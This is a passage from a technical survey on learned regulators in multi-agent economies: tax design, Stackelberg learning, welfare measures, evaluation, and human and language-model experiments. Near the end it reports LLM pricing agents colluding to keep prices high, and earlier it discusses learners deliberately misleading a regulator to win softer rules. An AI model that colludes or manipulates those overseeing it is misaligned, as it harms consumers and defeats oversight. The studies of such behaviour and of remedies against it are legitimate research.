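Many learners don't fit the no-regret assumption. Huang and colleagues point out that achieving no regret typically requires careful use of the whole history, while people rely heavily on recent experience. They study *Markovian* agents, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and current rewards. These include many policy-gradient learners. The regulator knows the game but not the agents' learning rule. It has a list of candidate rules that it can simulate, but it gets only one attempt with the real agents and can't reset them.

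They first tested this in the stag hunt with learners whose average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. One regulator assumed the slow rate, one assumed the fast rate, and one updated its beliefs about the rate as it watched the learners. A run succeeded if final welfare came within 0.01 of the maximum:

| Regulator | Slow learners: success | Cost | Fast learners: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
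| Assumes slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A regulator that assumes the learners are fast saves money if they are, but usually fails if they are slow. The regulator that updates its beliefs does nearly as well as the better choice in each case, though it still fails with 13% of the slow learners.

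A second experiment included "avaricious" agents, which learn more slowly when payments are high and so collect them for longer. These agents behave normally until payments pass a threshold, so small payments can't reveal them. Each of the ten agents could be one of three types, which gave 59,049 possible combinations. A regulator that chose its payments to expose the differences between types identified them almost perfectly in 30 steps, while one that chose payments at random needed more than 300. Huang and colleagues programmed the avaricious agents to slow down, but a far-sighted agent could work out for itself that it would earn more by doing so.

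### Learners who look ahead

A far-sighted learner accepts a loss now if its behavior will lead the regulator to adopt a softer rule later. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) mentions the simple tactic of rejecting a good offer so that the leader makes a better one.

Suppose a worker can work full time, earning 10 at an effort cost of 4, or part time, earning 5 at an effort cost of 1.5. The tax rate is 40% in the first year. The regulator doesn't know how the worker responds to taxes, so it treats the first year as a test. If the worker works full time, the regulator keeps the rate at 40%. If the worker works part time, the regulator concludes that the tax discourages work and cuts the rate to 10%.

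At 40%, full-time work is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to the worker and part-time work 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. At 10%, full-time work is worth 9 − 4 = 5. In the second and last year, the worker has no reason to pretend and works full time either way. Suppose it values next year's payoff half as much as this year's:

| First-year choice | Year 1 | Year 2, regulator reacts at once | Total | Year 2, regulator waits | Total |
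|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Part time | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

If the regulator reacts at once, the worker works part time in the first year, giving up 0.5 to gain 3 in the second, and tax revenue over the two years falls from 8 to 3. If the regulator waits until after the second year to use the first year's result, the worker loses 0.5 by working part time and gains nothing.

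A no-regret learner would never do this consistently, because regret is calculated with each year's tax held fixed. By that measure, the part-time worker had a regret of 0.5. The guarantees for steering therefore don't cover learners who deliberately accept regret to change the rules.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn delay into a general remedy. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the learner multiplies the value of each further round by $\gamma$, and the leader ignores each action for $D$ rounds. Everything the learner could gain from influencing the leader is then worth at most

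$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learner won't give up more than this limit in immediate payoff, so its actions always earn within that amount of a best response. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 44 rounds brings the limit just below 0.1. The leader still needs a learning method that tolerates small errors, because the learner may mislead it whenever doing so loses little immediate payoff.

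A regulator that keeps its tax fixed for a batch of rounds gets part of this benefit, but behavior near the end of a batch still affects the next tax almost immediately. Haghtalab and colleagues fix this by running two copies of the regulator's learning algorithm in alternating batches, so at least one full batch passes before a copy uses what it learned from its last one. This at most doubles the regulator's losses from learning. In some games, a method designed around the delay does much better. For a seller learning what price to charge, for example, the delay adds a loss proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which doesn't grow with the number of rounds except for logarithmic factors.

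Delay works only if learners are impatient. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) criticizes this approach for requiring the follower to discount the future more heavily than the leader. That assumption may be reasonable for a government and a worker who expects to change jobs, but less so for a large company with a long planning horizon. Delay also slows the regulator's response to real changes in the economy.

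Another approach is to limit how much any one learner can affect the rule. Haghtalab and colleagues mention that researchers in mechanism design have done this with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that one participant's data barely changes the outcome. A single worker among millions already has little influence on a national tax rate, but each of the four learners in the AI Economist would have much more, as would a large group of taxpayers acting together.

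Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much the learner's deception can cost. A leader tries to estimate one private number, the follower's type, and the follower can distort its behavior up to a total budget $C_T$ over $T$ rounds. The leader's total loss compared with knowing the type is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min(C_T, T)\}.$$

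If the follower's budget for distorting its behavior stays small, the loss grows only logarithmically. If the follower can distort its behavior by a constant amount every round, the loss grows in proportion to $T$. No estimation method can prevent this, because a leader that can tell two similar types apart gives one of them a reason to imitate the other. A simple averaging rule achieves the best possible rate even when the leader doesn't know the follower's budget.

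Slight manipulation can help the leader. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, the leader uses a crude rule that on average estimates the type at 46% of its true value. The follower wants the leader to overestimate, so its distortion partly corrects this error. A small manipulation budget lowers the leader's loss by about 0.3%, but a larger one raises it by about 6%.

### Shaping how others learn

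Learners can use the regulator's methods on one another. Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on how other players learn. The best-known method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. With two players, a LOLA player climbs the gradient of

$$J_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + h\,\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big),$$

which is its own return after the other player's next update. MetaGrad and Baumann and colleagues' planner use everyone's welfare instead.

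*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's drawbacks: it requires knowledge of the other player's learning rule, its derivatives are noisy, and it accounts only for the immediate effect on the other player. A later method, M-FOS, avoids these problems by treating the other player's whole learning process as the environment. M-FOS observes how its behavior changes the other player over many episodes and learns what works best in the long run, much as a leader does in a Stackelberg POMDP.

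Advantage Alignment adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes. The term multiplies two quantities: how much better or worse than expected the game has gone for the player so far, and how much an action benefits each of the other players. A player therefore becomes more likely to help the others when it has done better than expected, and less likely when it has done worse. The method needs neither second derivatives nor a separate outer loop, and it works with more than two players and with neural-network policies.

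A regulator can rely on how its learners adapt, or it can choose a rule that works for almost any learner. In the data sharing game, a 50% tax makes cooperating better than defecting by 0.5, whatever the other player does. A learner with an average regret of 0.01 therefore defects in at most 2% of rounds, whichever algorithm it uses. With a 25% tax and a bonus for mutual cooperation, the regulator would have to know where the learners start and how fast they learn. Huang and colleagues' 13% success rate shows how poorly a regulator can do when it guesses wrong about its learners.

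### When shaping becomes manipulation

Contracts give learners some protection. In contract theory, a principal promises an agent payments that depend on outcomes it can observe, such as sales, because it often can't observe the agent's actions. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this from single decisions to long tasks, in which the agent learns a policy while the principal learns to guide it with a series of contracts. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) sets out the usual conditions. Payments go only from the principal to the agent, and agents should reject contracts that would leave them worse off on average, whereas taxpayers have to pay the regulator and can't reject the tax.

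The right to refuse helps only an agent that can judge what it is accepting. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal and an agent with different beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes. The principal must infer the agent's beliefs to design a good contract, but it could also underpay an agent it knows is too optimistic. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal learned a nearly optimal payment share in 3,000 episodes, but the agent had finished training and couldn't adapt, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent that keeps learning could resist or mislead the principal. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) covers the harder case, in which the principal and the agents all learn.

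One useful test for manipulation is whether a scheme would still work if the learners knew about it. The stag hunt payments would still work, since a player who understands them has even more reason to hunt. So would a 50% tax in the data sharing game. Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy already assumes that the learner knows the leader's algorithm. The trick in Deng and colleagues' game would fail, because a learner that knew about the switch would play Left for 500 rounds and Middle for the next 500. The learner would earn 550 instead of 0, and the leader would lose 1 per round on average.

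A temporary bonus in the data sharing game is harder to judge. With a 25% tax, the players keep cooperating after the bonus ends only until they notice that defecting would earn them more. The regulator exploits a weakness in how they learn, but both players earn about 5 instead of 1. Most people would probably forgive this, but a regulator with worse aims could use the same technique just as effectively.

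A scheme can pass the test and still be unfair. For example, a government can openly announce a harsh tax that nobody can escape. Training a regulator only to raise welfare also doesn't discourage tricks, because its score is the same whether learners cooperate out of self-interest or confusion. A designer can rule out a bait-and-switch by making the regulator commit to one unchanging rule, but then it can't use temporary bonuses, even where they would help everyone.

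## How welfare is defined and how a trained regulator is tested

A regulator learns to raise the value of its welfare formula, so a formula that leaves out something important will lead to bad policies even if training works perfectly. Five formulas are common. Let $u_i$ be learner $i$'s utility, $C_i$ its income after taxes and transfers, and $N$ the number of learners. The last two columns of the table show each formula applied to an economy of three learners, with utility equal to income.

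| Measure | Formula | Incomes 10, 20, 70 | Incomes 25, 30, 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i$ | 33.3 | 30 |
| Inverse-income-weighted utility | $\sum_i \omega_i u_i$, with $\omega_i \propto 1/C_i$ | 18.3 | 29.4 |
| Equality times productivity | $E \sum_i C_i$ | 40 | 80 |
| Worst-off learner | $\min_i u_i$ | 10 | 25 |
| Nash product | $\prod_i u_i$ | 14,000 | 26,250 |

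The equality measure $E$ comes from the Gini index $G$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N\sum_i C_i}, \qquad E = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G.$$

$E$ is 1 when all incomes are equal and 0 when one learner has everything. In the first economy, the gaps between the three pairs of learners are 10, 50 and 60. The double sum counts each gap twice, so $G = 240/600 = 0.40$ and $E = 1 - 1.5 \times 0.40 = 0.40$. Total income is 100, so equality times productivity is 40. In the second economy, total income is 90, but $E$ is 0.89 and the product is 80. A regulator that maximises average income would choose the first economy, while one that maximises equality times productivity would choose the second.

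### What each formula leaves out

Average utility depends on who gets what only through the shape of the utility function. If each extra coin is worth less to a learner than the last, moving coins from rich to poor raises the average. The size of this gain depends on the curvature $\eta$. Leaving out effort, the first economy still has the higher average at the AI Economist's value of $\eta = 0.23$, but the second has the higher average at $\eta = 0.5$.

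Zheng and colleagues weight each learner by the inverse of its income, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. In the first economy, the poorest learner gets 61% of the weight and the richest 9%. The weights depend only on income, so a learner that is poor because it prefers to rest counts as much as an equally poor one that can't find work.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which language models play both the workers and the tax planner. Its welfare formula divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and adds up the results, without scaling the weights to add up to 1. Taken literally, this formula can give a higher welfare score when everyone is poorer. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5, effort costs nothing and there are no taxes. If everyone earns 100, each worker has a utility of 18 and adds 18/100 = 0.18 to welfare. If everyone's income falls to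 25, each worker's utility falls to 8, but each adds 8/25 = 0.32. Weights that add up to 1 avoid this problem because they stay the same when all incomes fall by the same proportion.

Equality times productivity has an odd property that is easier to see after some algebra. Substituting the formula for $E$ and sorting the learners from poorest ($k=1$) to richest ($k=N$) gives

$$E\sum_i C_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\, C_{(k)}.$$

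With three learners, the weights are 2, 1 and 0, so the first economy scores 2 × 10 + 20 = 40. The richest learner's income has weight 0 however many learners there are, so giving that learner another 1,000 coins would leave the score at 40. In the AI Economist, the top earner therefore affects this objective only through the taxes it pays and the trade it brings to others. The formula also leaves out effort, so a policy that makes everyone work to exhaustion for slightly more income counts as an improvement.

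The worst-off measure depends only on the learner with the lowest utility. The Nash product includes every learner's utility, but it falls to zero if any learner's utility is zero, and it makes no sense with negative utilities because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, defend the Nash product with a proof. They consider a single policy that affects several people and set four requirements for a welfare measure:

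1. A policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody must score higher.
2. The ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio between each person's returns under them.
3. Swapping people's names must not change the score.
4. If one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two must match its score.

Only the Nash product, or an increasing function of it, meets all four requirements. The worst-off measure fails the first two. A generalised Gini measure, which weights people by their rank, fails the second. Equality times productivity is a generalised Gini measure, apart from its scale. It gives the richest learner zero weight, so it also fails the first requirement.

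The proof depends mainly on the second requirement, which is open to doubt. It implies that doubling a rich person's income from 70 to 140 exactly offsets halving a poor person's from 10 to 5, and many people would disagree. The worst off do have some protection, because Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest Nash product gives each of $N$ people at least $1/N$ of what they would get under the policy that is best for the worst-off person.

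The choice of welfare formula can change which tax looks better. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the Saez tax always scored higher than the US federal schedule on inverse-income-weighted utility, but often scored lower on equality times productivity, especially with ten learners. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the AI Economist's ranking holds only if people respond to taxes only through the actions in the simulation. Real taxpayers can also hide income, for example.

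### Counting the cost of incentives

Redistribution cancels out of total income, but it can still change the other measures, which is the point of it.

A bonus paid from outside adds money, and the score depends on how the designer accounts for it. Suppose both players in the data sharing game cooperate, earn 5 each and receive a bonus of 1 each:

| Treatment of the bonus | Welfare per player |
|---|---|
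| Left out | 5 |
| Counted as the players' income | 6 |
| Counted as a cost | 4 |
| Counted as both | 5 |

If the welfare score counts the regulator's bonuses only as income for the learners, the regulator can raise the score without limit by handing out money, even if nobody's behaviour changes. If the score leaves the bonuses out, payments don't lower it, so the regulator can pay any amount for any behaviour, such as 1,000 for an action that benefits the group by 5.

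Counting the bonus as both income and cost is reasonable when a coin is worth the same to the payer and the recipient. But it gives the regulator no reason to keep payments small, since payments of any size cancel out.

Yang and colleagues count payments only as a cost in Escape Room. This is strict, because the players who pull the lever benefit from the money, but it encourages the regulator to pay no more than necessary. MetaGrad learns from welfare in the episode after a payment, which does not include that payment, so it needs a separate cost term during training. In testing, Yang and colleagues subtract each episode's payments from that episode's score to make the comparison with other methods fair.

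### Testing a trained regulator

Researchers have used parts of the following procedure to test a regulator once it has finished training:

1. Freeze the regulator's policy and train fresh learners under it until they stop improving.
2. Freeze all the learners except one, retrain that one and measure how much it gains. Do this for each learner.
3. Repeat the test with different random seeds and different starting behaviour.
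4. Compare welfare with a known optimum or, if there is none, with the best fixed policy.

Testing the regulator on fresh learners shows whether welfare depends on the policy or on the path of training. If the regulator in the data sharing game withdraws a bonus and ends with a 25% tax, the original learners may still be cooperating, but fresh learners would drift towards defection. If the temporary bonus is part of the policy, the fresh learners should receive it too. The test also exposes temporary successes, such as MetaGrad's early welfare peak.

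The retraining in the second step measures exploitability, the most that any learner could gain by changing its policy alone:

$$\max_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\Big].$$

If no learner could earn more by changing only its own strategy, the learners are at a Nash equilibrium. A flat training curve is weaker evidence of equilibrium. In the data sharing game with a 50% tax, two learners who cooperate 2% of the time earn 1.08 each and improve so slowly that they seem to have finished learning, but either one could earn 1.57 by always cooperating.

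The retrained learner may miss the best deviation, so the measured gain is only a lower bound. In this example, a learner that continued from its current policy would show almost no gain. The learner should start from scratch, preferably with more than one learning method. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns systems with thousands of agents, does this by training three challengers with different methods and keeping the one that earns the most.

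Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an economy with 100 consumers who also work, 10 firms and a government that sets taxes. After training them all, they retrained one type of agent at a time. Over ten seeds, the reward consumers gained from retraining was less than 3% of what they had gained in the original training. The equivalent figure was less than 10% for firms and less than 1% for the government. Most of the gains from retraining were much smaller.

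These figures don't rule out profitable deviations by individuals, because all 100 consumers changed their policies together. Suppose both players in the data sharing game cooperate without a tax. Retraining them together can't raise their average above 5, so the test would show no gain, even though either player could gain 1 by defecting alone. Curry and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and chose for practical reasons to test whole types. They also continued training the existing policies instead of starting from scratch, which makes it easier to miss a better policy far from the current one.

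The government's low figure is weak evidence that its taxes were good. A regulator works by changing what learners do, so testing it against frozen learners misses most of its effect. In the data sharing game, even a useless tax would pass this test. The test is somewhat more informative in Curry and colleagues' economy, where consumers and firms observe the tax rates and can respond without further training. But a proper test has to try other policies and let the learners adapt to each one.

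The comparison in the fourth step catches a regulator that has settled on a mediocre policy, or a complicated one that does no better than a constant tax. Curry and colleagues' trained government achieved welfare between 3,000 and 4,000, depending on the run, while the best fixed tax they tried achieved 3,160, so the learned policy was sometimes worse. They put the improvement for the best outcome at almost 15%, which would mean a welfare of about 3,630, but the top of their stated range would be a 27% improvement. Either figure favors the learned policy because it comes from the best of several runs. A fair comparison would give the fixed taxes the same number of runs and compare the whole range of results.

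A known optimum is more informative than a baseline because it shows how much room for improvement remains. The optimum is known in Escape Room and in the one-step economy where the AI Economist matched Saez's formula. In Cleanup, where it is unknown, Yang and colleagues trained a single policy to control both learners and used its score to estimate the best possible result.

### Several equilibria under one policy

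Repeating the test matters most when a policy has several equilibria. Suppose nine runs end with a welfare of 5 and one ends with 1. The average is 4.6, which no run produced, and anyone deciding whether to adopt the policy would want to know about the bad outcome. A report should therefore give the range of outcomes and how often each occurred.

Game theorists describe this range with two ratios. The price of anarchy is welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Both are at most 1 when welfare is positive, and higher is better. (When researchers measure costs instead of benefits, the ratios are at least 1 and lower is better.) In the data sharing game, leaving the value of the bonus out of welfare, they are:

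| Policy | Welfare in equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25% tax and a bonus of 1 | 1, 2 or 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 50% tax | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A regulator that scored the last two policies by their best runs, similar to optimistic tie-breaking, would rate them equally, even though only the 50% tax rules out the bad outcome.

Simulations can miss the worst equilibrium, which makes the price of anarchy look better than it is. If one starting point in ten leads to a bad outcome, five runs will miss it 59% of the time and ten runs 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to reduce the risk below 5%. The tax experiments in Gather-Trade-Build used three to ten runs. Deliberately varying the starting behaviour is more efficient than relying on random seeds, especially if one starting point is how people behave now.

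Curry and colleagues found that even a few runs produced several different outcomes. When firms could export goods, the economies settled into widely varying patterns of prices, wages and consumption. Without exports, most runs ended with very low wages and little work or production, and changing the tax rate made no difference to welfare. One outcome was much better, which suggests that the others were stuck in a bad equilibrium. Averaging these runs would therefore be a poor way to judge what taxes could achieve.

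### What recent benchmarks check

*EconGym*, a 2025 benchmark, compares 33 combinations of methods for running a government's taxes, pensions and central bank. It reports one set of figures for each combination, with no range. One combination, in which the reinforcement learning method PPO controls all three, appears twice. In one entry the economy lasts 5 years and welfare is −89,100, and in the other it lasts 54 years and welfare is 996,000. The benchmark doesn't explain the difference. Two other pairs of entries differ only in how the central bank makes decisions but have identical results in every column, so either the central bank had no effect or the table contains an error.

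The simulated households in these experiments imitate the behaviour of real households in a 2022 survey and don't relearn under each new policy. The experiments are therefore open to the Lucas critique, the objection that past behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy because people adapt to it. The results may still be useful for studying population ageing or pension funding, but they don't show how households would adjust to a tax designed by a learning regulator.

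*EconGym* also shows how much the choice of measure matters. It favours combinations of economic rules and AI, one of which produced the highest GDP and a welfare of 1.17 million. A central bank following a standard interest-rate formula, with no other active policy, produced a lower GDP but higher welfare, at 1.26 million. Another combination produced a Gini index of 0.00, or perfect equality, but the economy collapsed after two years.

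Karten and colleagues come closer to the full procedure. They let workers adapt to each tax schedule for a simulated year before measuring welfare, and compare the learned schedule with the Saez and US federal ones. They also report that welfare rose from 62% of the Stackelberg optimum with 8-step tax years to 90% with 128-step years, with no further gain from longer years. They infer that workers have adapted because utility stops changing after about 120 steps, but this does not show whether any worker could do better.

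The most thorough example comes from electricity markets. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, note that most simulations in their field rely on training curves, even when the simulations are used to compare market rules. They first trained one power company against a rival with fixed bids, where they could calculate the highest possible profit, and the learner came within about 3.3% of it. They then trained all the companies together, froze them, and retrained each one while the others stayed frozen. No company could increase its profit by more than 1.27%, and the average gain was about 0.2%.

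The market rules in this experiment were fixed, so the test evaluates only the learners, not a regulator. Using the test to choose between rules would mean repeating it for every candidate rule, with a separate retraining run for each company and seed. Xu and colleagues also used the same learning algorithm for the test as for the original training, so the test could miss the same profitable bids that the training missed.

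## Whether a learned policy works on people and language models

A tax that works on freshly trained learners may fail on people. One reason is that patterns in data collected under one policy may not hold under another, a point the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976 and now known as the Lucas critique.

In the data sharing game, settled players defect at tax rates of 0, 10%, 20% and 30%, but would cooperate at 40%. An analyst with records from only the first four rates would see no sign that the tax makes a difference.

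In the 2022 version of the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues claim that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its simulated taxpayers adapt to each new tax. This is true inside the simulator, where learners that train under a 40% tax will find that cooperating earns them more reward, even if nobody has ever charged that rate. But the simulation only predicts how those learners would respond. Real players may have different goals or learn differently.

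Even a small difference in goals can matter. Suppose each player also cares about the other's after-tax income, with weight $w$. The gain from cooperating changes from $3x-1$ to

$$3x - 1 + w\,(5-3x).$$

Selfish players ($w=0$) cooperate when the tax is above 33%. Slightly generous players ($w=0.1$) cooperate above 19%, and slightly spiteful ones ($w=-0.1$) above 45%. A regulator that trained on selfish learners and settled on a 40% tax would see full cooperation in simulation but none from the spiteful players.

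Zheng and colleagues assume that taxpayers are rational because tax decisions have high stakes and come up repeatedly. They warn against applying their conclusions from Gather-Trade-Build to the real world.

### Trying the AI Economist's tax on people

In the 2020 version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues tested a learned tax on US participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Groups of four played a simplified version of the simulated economy in five-minute episodes. They faced four tax systems in random order: no tax, the US federal schedule, the Saez tax and the learned tax. Each participant received \$5 plus a bonus of up to \$10 based on after-tax income and the effort spent on building, for an average of \$11.26 for about half an hour.

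The researchers had to change the game for human players. They switched off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Moving and gathering no longer required labour, while building required 50% more. The screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build. People earned less than the simulated learners, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three but kept the rates the same. The learned tax was a fixed schedule with high rates on middle incomes and did not react to the economy each year.

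In the first batch of 57 episodes, the learned tax did significantly better than no tax on equality times productivity, and about as well as the Saez and US taxes. In the second batch of 68 episodes, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on inverse-income-weighted utility.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The learned tax didn't repeat the 16% lead over the Saez tax that the AI Economist had in simulation. To remove episodes with connection problems or idle players, the researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 episodes because total output was below 1,000 coins. But a tax that discourages work also lowers output, so the rule could have excluded some of a tax's worst results. The statistical test for the first batch also overstated the certainty of the result, because it treated the four players in an episode as separate data points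 although they shared one score.

People also blocked one another's access to materials and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated learners didn't do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trading in the human experiment. In the original simulation, the learned tax worked partly by encouraging the best builder to buy more materials from the others, which people couldn't do. The tax still did reasonably well in an economy quite unlike the one it was trained for, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether the simulation had predicted people's behaviour correctly.

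### A redistribution rule that people voted on

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues started from human behaviour instead. In their investment game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player, the "head", always receives 10 coins per round. The other three, the "tails", each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins.

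If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so everyone has a reason to let the others pay. Koster and colleagues compared this rule with two others. Suppose the head contributes 5 of its 10 coins and each tail contributes all 4 of its coins. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Basis for payment | Head receives | Each tail receives |
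|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head pays in 5 coins and gets back 3.9. In the experiments, tails with fewer coins than the head learned to contribute more under this rule, but the head didn't.

The researchers trained a neural network to find a more popular rule:

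1. They collected data from people playing the game under many different rules.
2. They trained simulated players to predict how much a person would contribute next, given what had happened so far.
3. They trained the regulator by policy gradient to win the simulated players' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. A simulated player was more likely to vote for the rule that paid it more relative to the coins it received.
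4. They tested the learned rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The simulated players learn by imitating people, not by reinforcement, so their training doesn't reward them for earning coins. They have a memory and can react to payments during a game, but their networks stay fixed while the regulator trains. The setup therefore has an outer loop, in which the regulator learns, but no inner loop of learners pursuing their own rewards.

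The regulator's gradient still has to account for changes in behaviour. One part of the gradient measures how a different division of the fund would change payments and therefore votes, and the other measures how those payments would change the probabilities of later contributions. The regulator can calculate the second part because it has access to the simulated players' networks.

The Lucas critique applies again when simulated players are trained by imitation, because they learned from behaviour under earlier rules. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the regulator could try rules outside the human data, where the simulated players had to extrapolate. Researchers can correct extrapolation errors directly by testing the rule on new people and retraining with their data.

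The final rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Each group of people played under two rules and then voted on which to play again for money:

| Alternative | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
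| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The human referees had about an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote they won. The learned rule's closest rival was the liberal egalitarian rule. Under the most unequal starting conditions, the learned rule received 47.4% of the votes in that matchup, which was not reliably different from a tie.

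The comparison with self-interested players is the most informative about bi-level learning. Koster and colleagues gave each of these players one adjustable number, the fraction of its coins to contribute. After every round, the player adjusted this number in the direction that would have raised its own immediate return. When players started with unequal amounts, the regulator trained on them learned to pay mostly those who started with less. When real people played under this rule, the player who started with the most soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When players started with equal amounts, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

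So a regulator can do worse with people when it trains on learners that pursue only their own reward. However, the experiment tested only one simple kind of learner. This learner considered only the current round and knew the redistribution rule exactly, while people had to discover the rule by playing. Training on more realistic learners might have produced a better rule.

### Language models as workers

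Language-model workers can adapt to a tax through new text in their prompts while their weights stay fixed, which is also how Gasztowtt and colleagues' language-model regulator adapts. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), all the agents run on one model with fixed weights and differ only in their prompts. The population changes between episodes.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes LLM sellers that learned to keep prices stable together without an explicit agreement, through improvements to their prompts alone. The strategies also worked in markets that the agents hadn't seen.

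The workers and the tax planner in *LLM Economist* also adapt through their prompts. Karten and colleagues built the simulation as follows:

1. They drew 100 workers' skills from a distribution that matches US census data on incomes. They gave each worker an age, an occupation, a gender and a short biography. One, for example, is a 32-year-old founder of a technology company who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success.
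2. At each step, a worker reads its recent income and taxes and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Its income is its skill multiplied by its hours.
3. After a tax year of 128 steps, the planner reads a summary of incomes, utilities and welfare, along with the best taxes so far. It then changes the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points.
4. The simulation divides the tax revenue equally among the workers, who adapt to the new rates for another year.

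All the agents run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and their prompts help them a lot. In one prompt, the researchers tell a worker that reducing its hours lowered its utility, so it should work more. This is a simple search rule written in words, and much of its logic comes from the researchers rather than the model. The planner's results also depend on its prompts. It reached 84.9% of the highest possible welfare when instructed to try new taxes first and then settle on the best, but only 63% without the instruction to settle.

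In the main tax experiment, each worker's utility also depends on whether it is satisfied with its taxes. A language model judges this from the worker's biography. One entrepreneur, for instance, was satisfied because it kept 68% of each extra dollar and its target was 65%. The researchers chose the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a mismatch of one tax bracket would halve a worker's utility.

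The planner's tax raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, while the Saez tax raised it by 114%. The Saez tax also did better in a simpler economy with three tax brackets and no penalty for dissatisfaction. These detailed results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner's tax improves on the Saez tax.

The researchers found the Saez taxes by starting from the planner's solution and testing variations, so these taxes aren't an independent comparison. Their success shows that there was a better tax close to the one the planner chose. Part of the 93% gain may also come from making workers happier with the tax, rather than from better work or redistribution. Removing a penalty that halves everyone's utility would raise welfare by 100%, and by the last tax year a typical worker had regained almost all the utility lost to this penalty. The experiment therefore shows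 that a language model can improve a tax through trial and error, but the size of the gain is weak evidence about real taxpayers.

Many of the gradient methods for regulators don't work when the learner is a prompted language model. MetaGrad and LIO differentiate through changes to the learner's weights, but only the text of the prompt changes. The hypergradient formula needs the second derivatives of the learner's return, which aren't available. Thoma and colleagues' method needs only observations of behaviour, but it assumes that action probabilities depend on long-run rewards in a particular way, which may not hold for a prompted language model.

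A regulator can still use methods that score whole policies, such as evolution strategies, bandits or Bayesian optimisation. If researchers train the workers' weights by reinforcement learning, as Piche and colleagues did, meta-gradients become possible again, but they would take a lot of computation with large models.

### Stopping language models from colluding

Some of the clearest evidence on regulating language models comes from simulated markets. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices under two different prompts. Neither prompt told them to collude, but one led to significantly higher prices and profits. Garra then tried three remedies.

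In these experiments, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the Nash equilibrium level for two competing sellers. Subtracting the expected damages for collusion from the sellers' profits worked better. It brought prices under the more collusive prompt close to the Nash level, and prices no longer differed significantly between the two prompts. Adding a seller that set prices at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the Nash level for a market with such a seller.

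*Institutional AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for markets in which companies choose how much to produce. Language models can collude by dividing the markets among themselves. Published rules with automatic enforcement reduced collusion more than a ban in the prompt. People designed the rules in this experiment and in Garra's, so neither had an outer loop in which the regulator learned. In the earlier work on collusion, a platform did learn its rules, but its sellers were simple Q-learners.

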